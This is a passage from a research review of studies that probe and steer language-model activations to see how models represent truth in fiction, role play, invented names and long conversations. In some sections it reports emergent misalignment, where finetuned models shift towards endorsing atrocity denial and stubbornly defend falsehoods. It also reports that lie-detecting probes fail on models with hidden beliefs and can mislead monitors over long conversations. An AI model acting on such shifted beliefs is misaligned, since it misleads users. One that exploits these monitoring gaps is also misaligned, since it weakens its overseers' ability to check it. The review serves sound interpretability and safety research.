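Here a and b are the directions of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary along each direction. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but almost all the variation lies in fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can therefore look unrelated because they differ in dimensions that hardly affect any statement's score. The weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary version. Much of this is expected from geometry, since two probes that point the same way where the data vary will rank the data in the same order. The relationship also held in simulations without a language model. The result still undermines one argument for separate notions of truth, which is that probes trained on different subjects are often nearly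 perpendicular by the ordinary measure.

Ying and colleagues also removed directions from the activations in stages. They first removed the directions that worked for every kind of truth, then removed others shared by definitional, empirical and fictional truth. They still found directions that worked for one kind of truth and did little better than chance on the rest. Fiction therefore shares much of its truth signal with ordinary facts and has some of its own. The separate signal might come from how a model stores stories, or only from the wording of the statements, since Ying and colleagues warn that model-written text can contain accidental cues.

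Their steering experiment used a smaller Llama model and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised the log ratio of correct to wrong by 0.05 on average, or about 5% in the ratio. Steering along the general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction works poorly for factual questions because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The effects are small and rarely changed an answer. Because no question was about fiction, the experiment doesn't show whether a model uses the same direction to answer questions about Middle-earth and about France.

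### A third answer for invented things

A probe with only two labels must classify every statement as true or false, including "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are made up. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third label, "neither". They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and neither if both fall short.

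They trained three probes, for true, false and neither, and combined the results into one set of probabilities. They also changed which tokens the probes use. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", you can't tell whether the statement is true until "Latvia", so their method picks the most informative tokens from the final words instead of relying on the full stop. They tested it on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

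Ordinary two-way probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to abstain. The three-way probe did much better and carried over better to new subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, though they would be if a model placed every statement on a single scale. Steering along the "true" direction had a larger standardised effect on the correct ending of a sentence, relative to a random ending, than steering along a difference-of-means direction (0.44 against 0.16). Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not steer along the "neither" direction, so it isn't clear whether models use that signal.

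It is also unclear what the signal means. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad left out fiction because they wanted statements that a model could have learned nothing about. Their label for invented statements therefore marks a lack of information, as declining to answer does, rather than a belief that the thing doesn't exist. The probe may simply be detecting strange words. It reads the end of each sentence, and in the published examples of invented statements the end is always a made-up word, such as "Marbate" or "candigemia". Sentences that put Staakess in France, or Paris in Marbate, would be a better test.

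Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared made-up things with known fiction in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They tested 21 open models on the same three subjects. They placed 100 statements of one kind before a true statement and asked whether the final statement was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model accepted the true statement without the extra text but not with it. The table gives the median percentage of accepted statements that models retracted.

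| Text before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up entities, names like those in factual statements | 51% | 49% |
| Made-up entities, names like those in fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Known fiction, right and wrong about the story | 27% | 34% |
| Known fiction, only right about the story | 17% | 29% |

Made-up content was clearly more disruptive than known fiction for these two subjects, but the difference was less clear for medicines. We would expect this if a model keeps claims about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, separate from its knowledge of real geography, but has no story to which it can assign the made-up name Staakess. Statements that were true in their story were also less disruptive than a mixture of true and false ones, so the models seem to have been sensitive to truth within the fiction as well as to familiar names.

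But a retraction is weak evidence that the model lost a belief. The prompt gave no reason for the hundred statements, and Dies and colleagues counted both "neither" and "false" as retractions. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a reader might reasonably suspect that the next question is about an invented world too. Long stretches of strange names may also make a small model worse at multiple-choice questions.

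Dies and colleagues ran a parallel test on activations. They relabelled the made-up or fictional statements as true and retrained the probe, leaving the model and its activations unchanged. Retractions stayed below 8% for every subject, which shows that a probe can redraw its boundary to include the extra statements and still classify most real truths as true. This result is not evidence that the model's beliefs stayed firm while its answers changed.

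### Events that could not happen

Fiction also contains impossible events, and models appear to represent these separately from events that are merely unusual. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at four categories in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because "chilling a drink with yesterday" doesn't describe an event.

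For each pair of categories, the researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in a word or two, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer and one about baking it inside a sigh. They subtracted the model's activation at the full stop of one sentence from its activation at the full stop of the other, then averaged the differences over all the pairs. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along the resulting direction. They compared this method with classifying the sentences by the probability the model gave each one.

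In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability, sometimes by a wide margin. They also worked for sentences that broke different rules from those in training, such as a sentence about someone being born with two wings. In the most informative pairs, the nonsensical sentence contained words that are closely associated. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, while "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is merely odd. Sentence probability systematically favoured the microscope sentence, while the directions usually picked out the traveler sentence correctly.

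The directions also helped predict human judgements. Lepori and colleagues used activations from Gemma 2 9B to fit a simple model of whether people would judge an event possible. It gave cleaning a cloud a 9% chance of being judged possible, while a model fitted to sentence probability gave 57%. In fact, 5% of people judged it possible. People were almost evenly divided on staying awake for five days, for which the activation-based model gave 67% and the sentence-probability model gave 63%.

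Coarse distinctions appeared before fine ones, both during training and from earlier to later layers. Models first separated the inconceivable from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and finally the improbable from the impossible, a distinction young children also find hard.

In a preliminary steering test, Lepori and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B complete "Someone fed the child with a". Without steering, the completion was a spoon or a bottle of milk. Steering towards the impossible produced a video game and a snake, and steering towards the inconceivable produced a smile. Steering was less effective in other attempts. For example, Llama 3.2 3B, steered towards the inconceivable, still had someone hit a ball with a bat. The test measured success by how improbable the new text was under the unsteered model, which can't distinguish steering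 that has the intended effect from steering that merely damages the output.

These directions track how possible an event is, which is separate from whether it is real or fictional. Holmes lighting his pipe is a probable event involving a man who never existed. Frodo becoming invisible when he puts on the Ring is impossible but true in the story. Lepori and colleagues say that models represent the difference between real life and fantasy, but their sentences were about what can happen, and mostly concerned an unnamed "someone". A model could judge all of them correctly and still believe that Holmes existed. The experiments do establish that a model's activations can contain information about how far an event departs from the way the world works, beyond what is captured by the probability of the sentence describing it. A model would need something like this to find the worlds closest to ours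 in which a story is true, as Lewis's account requires.

### Whether a truth probe detects truth

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an early truth probe had picked up something other than truth. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences containing "not" (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). A probe that had learned only that "Paris" and "France" go together would fail in this way, because it would also accept "Paris is not in France".

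Marks and Tegmark found that training their probes on statements together with their opposites made the probes more reliable, as expected if the extra statements remove accidental cues. They also tested whether the probes detected likely text instead of truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model assigns a high probability to "France", which makes the sentence false, so false negated sentences tend to be more likely than true ones. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.89. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on datasets like this, while truth probes still worked, so likelihood can't be all that the truth probes detect.

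Their steering results are weaker evidence against the objection. In the 13-billion-parameter model, pushing activations along the direction for likely text moved false statements 0.70 of the way to "TRUE", close to the 0.85 for the truth direction. But they ran that test on ordinary sentences about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95, so the test could barely separate the two.

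Tests of transfer to fiction need the same control, since the famous facts of a story are also likely text. Dies and colleagues measured familiarity by the probabilities that models gave to the words, and found that false statements about the real world were on average more familiar than true statements about fiction. A probe that detected only familiarity should therefore rate a statement that puts a real city in the wrong country above the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, while a probe that detected whether a statement holds in its frame should do the reverse. Testing this requires ranking real and fictional statements together, which a separate AUROC for each kind of truth doesn't do.

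Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a system trained to predict text might track truth, just as evolution selected people for reproducing and they came to track truth along the way. They propose four standards that a state inside a model should meet, at least to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
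- **Coherence.** It respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a statement without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, as a belief, in deciding what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein stress that accuracy and coherence are not enough to show that a model's internal state represents belief. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where true claims are also easy to verify or widely believed. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data can't separate truth from these other properties. Coherence is satisfied by too many properties besides truth, such as "true at world w", which Herrmann and Levinstein list and where w could be any possible world. A state that recorded what is true in a consistent story about Middle-earth could therefore pass the coherence test as well as one that recorded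 what is true in our world.

Uniformity across subjects even favours the wrong candidate here. A direction for "holds in its frame" works for chemistry, geography and Tolkien alike, while a direction for actual truth should reject the claim that Frodo made his journey. The difference matters under the standard of correctness that Hofweber and colleagues set for belief, because a belief that Frodo made the journey would be defective, even though a state that marks the journey as holding in its frame works as it should.

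The remaining criterion is use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that activation as a belief. The test is hard to apply because what a model does also depends on its aims. For example, a model that aimed to get its user wet would recommend the apple if it believed that umbrellas keep people dry.

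Recent work on lying gives further reason for caution about treating probe results as evidence of belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that activation probes did much worse on models trained to have hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie, and concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many probes failed on models playing characters with false beliefs, and called for training data in which truth varies independently of the things that usually accompany it. Fiction could supply some of that data if researchers gave sentences such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" two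 labels, one for truth in the story and one for truth in the actual world.

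## Whether role play and long conversations change what a model represents as true

A chatbot playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may explain that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a medium that physicists of the time thought filled all space. The aether doesn't exist, and a good chatbot will say so once the role play ends. Researchers have used truth probes to test whether the model's internal representation of what is true changes along with its answers.

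### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false claims that the character probably believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The paper's online summary gives two examples for Darwin. He probably believed that the aether transmits light, and he would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both claims are false, any difference in how role play affects their scores is probably due to Darwin's opinion of them.

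The researchers put the model into character in three ways. They gave it an instruction such as "You are Charles Darwin", showed it up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, written in the first person and without the name, or finetuned it on 300 replies written in character. When asked about its identity, the model answered in character every time with the instruction, 98% of the time after finetuning, and about half the time with all 32 questions and answers, a method that worked badly for obscure people.

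Role play lowered the probe's scores for both true and false statements, but scores for believed falsehoods fell less than scores for rejected ones. This difference appeared for all 15 characters with all three methods. After finetuning, scores fell by an average of 0.07 for believed falsehoods and 1.67 for rejected ones. For comparison, a simple truth, such as that the Sun is larger than the Moon, normally scores about 2.

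After finetuning, the believed falsehoods still scored well below true claims. On a scale where simple false statements average 0 and simple true ones average 1, they rose from about 0.38 to 0.43, while claims that were accepted then and are true today scored 0.86. The starting score of 0.38 is surprisingly high, perhaps because abandoned scientific theories are more plausible than the plain falsehoods used to train the probe.

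Part of the effect also depends little on the particular character. When Llama was given 32 facts from the other characters' lives, the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods was three quarters as large as with the right biography. With neutral encyclopedia facts, it was more than a third as large. In Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, only the right biography had the effect.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the finetuned models would stand by a claim when challenged. They wrote the claim into the model's side of the conversation and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama stood by falsehoods its character believed 14% of the time, and by true claims 65% of the time. In one exchange, Darwin asserts that the aether carries light, then says that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. His backing down could be good acting, because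 the prompt used to write his training replies described him as modest and inclined to hedge. But that wouldn't explain the gap between false and true claims. The real Darwin didn't know which of his beliefs were false, so he could not have given those up so much more readily.

The model also did not take on Darwin's ignorance. Darwin would have rejected the claim that continents drift, so a model that had adopted his outlook should score that claim lower than truths he accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues found no reliable difference of this kind with any of the three methods.

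The appendix lists ten fictional characters as controls, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Sturgeon and colleagues left these out of the main analysis and give no separate figures for them. They say only that a character's falsehoods were protected about as strongly as those of historical people on Llama and less strongly on Qwen, possibly because the larger model knows more about fictional worlds. The comparison is hard to interpret because there is often no record of what a fictional character believes. Their summary notes, for example, that nobody knows what Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, thinks about most matters.

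Sturgeon and colleagues pool false claims about things that don't exist, such as Darwin's claim about the aether, with false claims about things that do, such as a mistaken theory of heredity. Their results therefore show how role play affects false claims in general, but a model might treat empty names, which refer to nothing, differently. Separating the two kinds of claim would be more useful for the question of reference.

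### What Darwin would say, and what is true

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a character believed from those the character rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003).

This matters because a model might have had only one way of registering that a claim was acceptable. In that case, representing the aether as something Darwin believed in would push it towards "true". Let θ be the truth direction, e the direction for "the character would endorse this", and x the activation for the claim about the aether. Moving the claim a distance c along e changes the truth score to

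θ·(x + ce) = θ·x + c(θ·e)

If the directions are perpendicular, θ·e is zero, so the truth score does not change however strongly the model marks the claim as Darwin's. Similarly, a historian needs to be able to report Priestley's opinions without changing their own view of whether those opinions are true.

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity can make related probes seem unrelated, so the cosine is weaker evidence here than the average scores. The truth probe gave an average of −1.10 to falsehoods the characters believed, −0.97 to falsehoods they rejected, and +0.41 to truths they accepted. So the probe did not score false claims as truer when they were the sort of thing a character would say.

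It is also unclear whether the second probe detects endorsement. A language model wrote the two sets of falsehoods from different instructions, and old scientific theories may sound different from errors that nobody of the period made. A probe that detected only old-fashioned science could be just as accurate, and its direction just as perpendicular to the truth direction. A better test would use one statement and two characters who disagreed about it, such as Priestley and Lavoisier on phlogiston, and check whether the probe's output changes with the character.

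### Training that goes deeper than a role

Some kinds of finetuning change a model far more than teaching it to talk like Darwin does. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues showed this with models trained to write insecure code. Sturgeon and colleagues produced it mainly by training on harmful medical advice, after which Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none. They then tested how it treated false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial and praise for dictators to harmless errors such as "Paris is the capital of Germany".

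They also tried Open Character Training, a more thorough method that shapes a character from written principles. The results for Llama form a rough spectrum:

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a character's replies | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the +0.12 in one place as a shift from the starting model and in another as a gap between believed and rejected claims. The +0.28 matches the average for the two categories that moved furthest, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% covers all 13 categories. Averaging their published figures for all 13 gives a shift of only about +0.11. They measured this shift at layer 56 of the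 model and the +0.05 at layer 30.

A fairer comparison used the same number of training examples (7,049), the same recipe and the same layer. In a Llama model trained to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace, the readings for falsehoods she believed rose by 0.17, and the model defended 3% of them. In the model trained on harmful advice, the readings for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.44, and the model defended 46% of its false claims. Emergent misalignment therefore changed the readings more than ordinary role play did, although both left the false claims short of "true".

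Whether the misaligned model believes its claims is less certain. It also defended harmless factual errors at a high rate, even though the probe's reading for those errors moved by only 0.01. A model can therefore defend a claim without any visible change in how strongly it represents the claim as true. The misaligned model also defended its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (55% against 35%). That would be odd if it had only become more likely to defend any claim, but would make sense if it had learned to give bad answers and stick to them.

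The shift about history is harder to dismiss. Training a Qwen model on insecure code moved atrocity denial by +0.23 toward true, and because the training examples were about programming, they had not simply taught it the claims. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. In Llama, a probe retrained after the harmful advice training had a cosine of 0.58 with the original, compared with about 0.97 for probes retrained after role play, including the fictional roles. The shift was not just a product of retraining the probe, because the original probe showed a larger shift for atrocity denial (+0.48) than the retrained one (+0.29).

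Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's picture of the world. Some of the difference may come from how the training data was labelled. In the main role-play experiment, an instruction naming the character was present in every finetuning example and during testing, so the model could attribute the claims to Darwin without changing its own view. The harmful medical advice had no comparable label marking it as somebody else's opinion. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the advice under an instruction to play a quack, then checking whether the truth readings still change when the instruction is removed.

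### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes without any finetuning. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and read the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Their main measure was a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

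Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, q is a question, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. The sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means the probe scores the factual answers higher overall, and a negative margin means the reverse.

Lampinen and colleagues first told Gemma that it was opposite day, as in the children's game, and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The probe's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, and its margin turned negative. The probe might only have been detecting which answer was appropriate, which is usually also the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to find a feature that tracked the facts in both.

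The new probe also reversed during longer conversations. In one, from earlier published research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the margins for questions on each conversation's topic had become negative, while those for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. It got 95% of the general questions right after either conversation, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on consciousness and from 78% to zero on chakras.

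Lampinen and colleagues replayed these conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it hadn't, and got similar results when Gemma did take part. In a scripted debate between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the reading switched back and forth as they took turns. When the chakras conversation ended with a request to review it for problems and then a self-critical reply, the readings shifted considerably back towards the facts.

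Stories had much less effect. After Gemma appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the readings for questions about that civilisation hardly changed. A story about a chatbot named Gemma becoming conscious changed the readings somewhat more, but far less than the conversation on the same subject did. These results are the study's most direct evidence that a model can write fiction about something without starting to represent it as real.

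The comparison isn't perfect, though. When a user asks a question after a finished story, the game, in Walton's terms, has ended, so the question is naturally taken to be about the real world. During a role play the game is still in progress, and a question is more likely to be part of it.

The effect of steering also depended on the point in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, just before the answer, that made Gemma more likely to say yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, steering in the same direction made it more likely to say no. The effect did not reverse for questions about consciousness. What a direction represents can evidently change during a conversation, so a probe that passed every test on isolated sentences might still mislead anyone using it to monitor a long conversation.

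### How one sentence affects the next

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler version of the same process in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave models premises, then a claim that the premises supported or contradicted. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the claim is that New York's shortest day is in June.

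In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, a probe trained on claims without premises gave claims an average probability of 0.50 of being true when no text came before them. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones, so even this probe's output depends partly on whether a claim follows from the preceding text.

Schouten and colleagues then changed the text to say that the supporting premises were incorrect. A model that accepted this should give the claim no more than 0.50, while one that relied only on its own knowledge of geography should stay at 0.78. The average was 0.59, closer to the result expected from accepting the text. They also compared two versions of another model, OLMo, and found that the one finetuned to follow instructions relied more on the text in its later layers.

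Much of the change in the probe's reading had nothing to do with reasoning. An unrelated premise changed it about 90% as much as a relevant one, and a string of random characters changed it slightly more than a relevant premise did. Training the probe on claims with premises roughly halved these errors. Any study that puts text in front of a claim therefore needs a control with irrelevant text, like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, the science questions were unaffected, which shows that a long conversation doesn't disrupt everything.

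Schouten and colleagues also altered the activations of the premises in a larger Llama 2 model. Shifting true premises towards "false" made claims the premises supported less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and claims they contradicted more probable. Whether a model represents one sentence as true therefore affects whether it represents the next as true. A conversation could drift this way, because if a model represents its earlier remarks about chakras as true, it will represent later claims that follow from them as more likely to be true.

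### Whether the findings conflict

In one study, a model plays Darwin and his errors still look false. In another, a model talks about chakras and the errors look true. The differences between the experiments explain much of this:

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues | Schouten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 2 7B |
| What comes first | An instruction, a biography or finetuning | A conversation on the topic of the questions | Premises that bear on the claim |
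| What the probe reads | A freestanding statement | "Yes" or "no" after a question | "Correct" or "incorrect" after a claim |
| Layers | Layer 30 of 80 | All layers from about a third of the way through | Layer 16 of 32 for the figures above |
| Probe's training data | Plain statements | Questions asked normally and on opposite day | Claims, with or without premises |

Model size is an unlikely explanation, because Llama is larger than any of the Gemma models, and within the Gemma family larger models changed more over a conversation. The smallest, with 4 billion weights, hardly changed at all. The choice of layer is also an unlikely explanation, because Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in the part of the model that corresponds to layer 30 of Llama.

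The model's own earlier statements are a better candidate. The chakras conversation contained many assertions about chakras. Darwin's biography covered such things as his birthplace and habits, and the finetuning used general questions, such as one about a smell that brings back memories. Neither was designed to argue for the aether. Schouten's results suggest that a claim's reading moves when the text contains premises for it, so Lampinen's conversations should have had a larger effect than a bare instruction to be Darwin. If this is right, having the model defend the aether as Darwin for ten turns before probing the claim should move the reading much further than +0.05. Nobody appears to have tried this.

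The wording of the questions matters too. Sturgeon's statements are about the world and mean the same whoever reads them, but Lampinen's questions include "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences such as seeing red), whose right answer depends on who "you" is. If the question is addressed to a character who is conscious in the role play, "yes" is true of that character. The reading can then reverse without any change in the model's view of any particular thing. This explanation fits the debate especially well because "you" refers to a different chatbot at each turn, but it would not explain a reversal on whether chakras exist.

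A third possibility is that the probes detect what is true within the current frame, the explanation considered earlier for their success on fiction. That fits the chakras conversation, the debate and the stories. But an instruction to be Darwin also sets up a frame, and the aether should have scored as true in it, but it didn't. To keep the frame explanation, we would also have to assume that a name alone sets up a much weaker frame than a conversation does. That assumption is reasonable, and the proposed experiment with Darwin would test it.

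The two studies do not contradict each other, and both found that role play leaves general knowledge largely intact. Gemma still answered science questions correctly after calling itself a god, and Llama continued to represent as true modern facts that Darwin could not have accepted. Readings on the topic under discussion are much less stable, at least in the few conversations tested so far.

### Whose belief a probe reads

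Murray Shanahan, who co-wrote the conversation study, argued with two colleagues in 2023 that we should describe a chatbot as playing a role instead of taking its apparent beliefs at face value. On this view, a chatbot that says it is a god no more believes it than an actor playing a god does. Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results this way. The readings changed almost as much when Gemma only processed somebody else's transcript. They also reversed from turn to turn in the debate, which is too quick for a change of mind but normal for a model playing two parts.

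According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a language model constantly works out which character suits the context. The helpful assistant is then one of these characters, and when it denies that phlogiston exists, it is in some sense also playing a part. This complicates the idea that a probe could reveal what the model believes apart from its roles. The neutral reading that Sturgeon and colleagues compare with Darwin's comes from plain factual sentences, which also suggest a kind of writer, presumably a modern and accurate one.

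In a 2025 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers asked what we talk to when we talk to a language model. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, his discussion sharpens the distinction between a system that plays a role and one that has realised it, meaning that it actually has the character's states. They try to measure that difference with their spectrum. By their tests, the model mostly plays Darwin, because in that role it abandons his errors when challenged and rarely reasons from them. The misaligned character is closer to being realised, since it reasons from its false claims in 82% of cases, compared with 36% for the historical characters.

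In another 2025 paper, Chalmers also proposed that researchers try to log an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. These are states such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case, so each log entry would need both a proposition and an attitude towards it. A truth probe scores the proposition, but the score alone does not distinguish believing it from supposing it for the length of a conversation.

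The log would also need to record whose attitude each entry describes. If every entry in the log of the consciousness debate were attributed to a single mind, that mind would appear to reverse itself at every turn. Attributing each entry to the character speaking gives two characters with constant positions, which is simpler and better predicts what each will say next. The probe in that experiment is therefore probably detecting the current speaker's position. A state that changes whenever the other character speaks does not count as the model's own belief, even in the modest working sense used here.

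In Darwin's case, by contrast, the probe still gave his characteristic errors low scores while the model spoke as him, and the model defended them much less often than his true claims. Something other than Darwin's opinions was affecting both the probe and the replies. The best candidate for the model's own belief is whatever stays the same when it changes characters. Researchers could look for this by probing the same claim about the aether while a model plays Darwin, a modern physicist and a novelist writing about Darwin, and then having each character choose the equipment for a real experiment on light.

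## Steering experiments on recognition, context and other people's beliefs

When Llama played Darwin, a truth probe gave low scores to falsehoods such as his claim about the aether, and the model usually gave them up when a user challenged them. The scores can't establish that the model gave them up because of what the probe detected, since activations carry a lot of information that has no bearing on a given answer. A probe could probably detect the length of a sentence about phlogiston, but that wouldn't show that the model uses the length to decide whether phlogiston exists. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information in the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

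### How steering works, and how it misleads

The basic operation is an addition:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the activation at some layer and token, d is a direction, and α is a number that sets how far and which way to move x along d. The direction might come from a probe's weights or from the difference between two average activations.

A large enough push in any direction will change something, so researchers compare the result with pushes of the same size in random directions. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, show why one random direction is not enough. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, sentences about things that had one colour in reality and another in a painting, and tried to switch its answer to the painted colour. Pushing along a difference of averages worked 48% of the time. Each of 20 random directions worked between 16% and 58% of the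 time, with an average of 40%, so a comparison with only one of them could have shown a large effect or none.

Another method replaces part of an activation with the same part from a different text, instead of adding to the activation. Training finds the part that best switches the answer. In one run of the painting experiment, copying along a single learned direction switched 88% of answers, compared with 58% for a random direction, and copying along four learned directions switched all of them.

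Training may produce a direction that forces an answer in a way the model never uses by itself. Researchers can check for this by deleting the learned direction from the activations during an ordinary run. If the behaviour then fails, but deleting a random direction does no harm, the model was probably relying on the learned direction. Researchers also need to check that unrelated answers stay the same, since an intervention that damages the whole model can look like a specific effect.

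### Recognising a name

A chatbot that doesn't recognise a name should say so instead of inventing facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of recognition in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

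They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large stock. They scored each direction by how selectively it was active:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

The best directions worked for all four kinds of thing. One was active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine", which don't exist.

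Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown things. Without steering, it declined to answer some of them. When they pushed its activations along the "unknown" direction, it declined nearly all of them, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Pushing along the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often than it did without steering. For example, it normally declined to answer a question about a made-up athlete called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when pushed in this direction.

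The pushes were about twice as large as the activations, which could take a model into states it never reaches in normal use, so the deletion test is important. In that test, Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the "unknown" direction, and the model declined far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

Recognising a name in this sense is different from believing that it refers to something:

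| | The model can recall facts about it | The model can't |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | LeBron James | An amateur player in a village league |
| It doesn't exist | Sherlock Holmes | Wilson Brown |

The experiment compared the columns of this table. Players, films, cities and songs listed in Wikidata are nearly all real, so most of the "unknown" ones were real but too obscure for the model to know. Holmes would count as known, because any model can give his address and name his creator.

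Steering along this direction also has an effect that changing a belief about existence should not have. Pushing a famous name towards "unknown" made later parts of the model draw less on the name when looking up facts. If the same thing happened with Holmes, the model would have trouble recalling Baker Street and Dr Watson, whereas a child who learns that Holmes never lived still remembers both. Pushing Wilson Brown towards "known" doesn't show that the model came to believe he exists, either. The model behaved as if it had something to recall about him, but it might do the same if it took him for a character in a novel.

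### Following the passage or the memory

A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied this in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, continued with the false answer 96% of the time.

Ortu and colleagues traced the outcome to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two heads in late layers attended to the false answer, "Google", in the first sentence and lowered its score, but did not raise the score of "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in the larger Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

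A later replication makes this look much less general. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, got similar results on the same two models, but on Llama 3.1 8B the best interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They could also get true answers from GPT-2 about half the time without changing its activations, by turning the second sentence into a question. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles and computers, with product names such as "Honda Aviator" that contain the right answer, so some of the true answers may have been copied from the prompt rather than recalled from memory.

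Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave the model an explicit choice. They showed Llama 3.1 8B a passage saying, for example, that the capital of France is London, told it either to ignore the passage or to rely on it alone, and asked for the capital. They finetuned the model until it did this well, then learned a single direction u, of length 1, at layer 16 that carried the instruction. To steer, they removed whatever the activation h had along u and put in a fixed amount c:

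h_new = h − (u·h)u + cu

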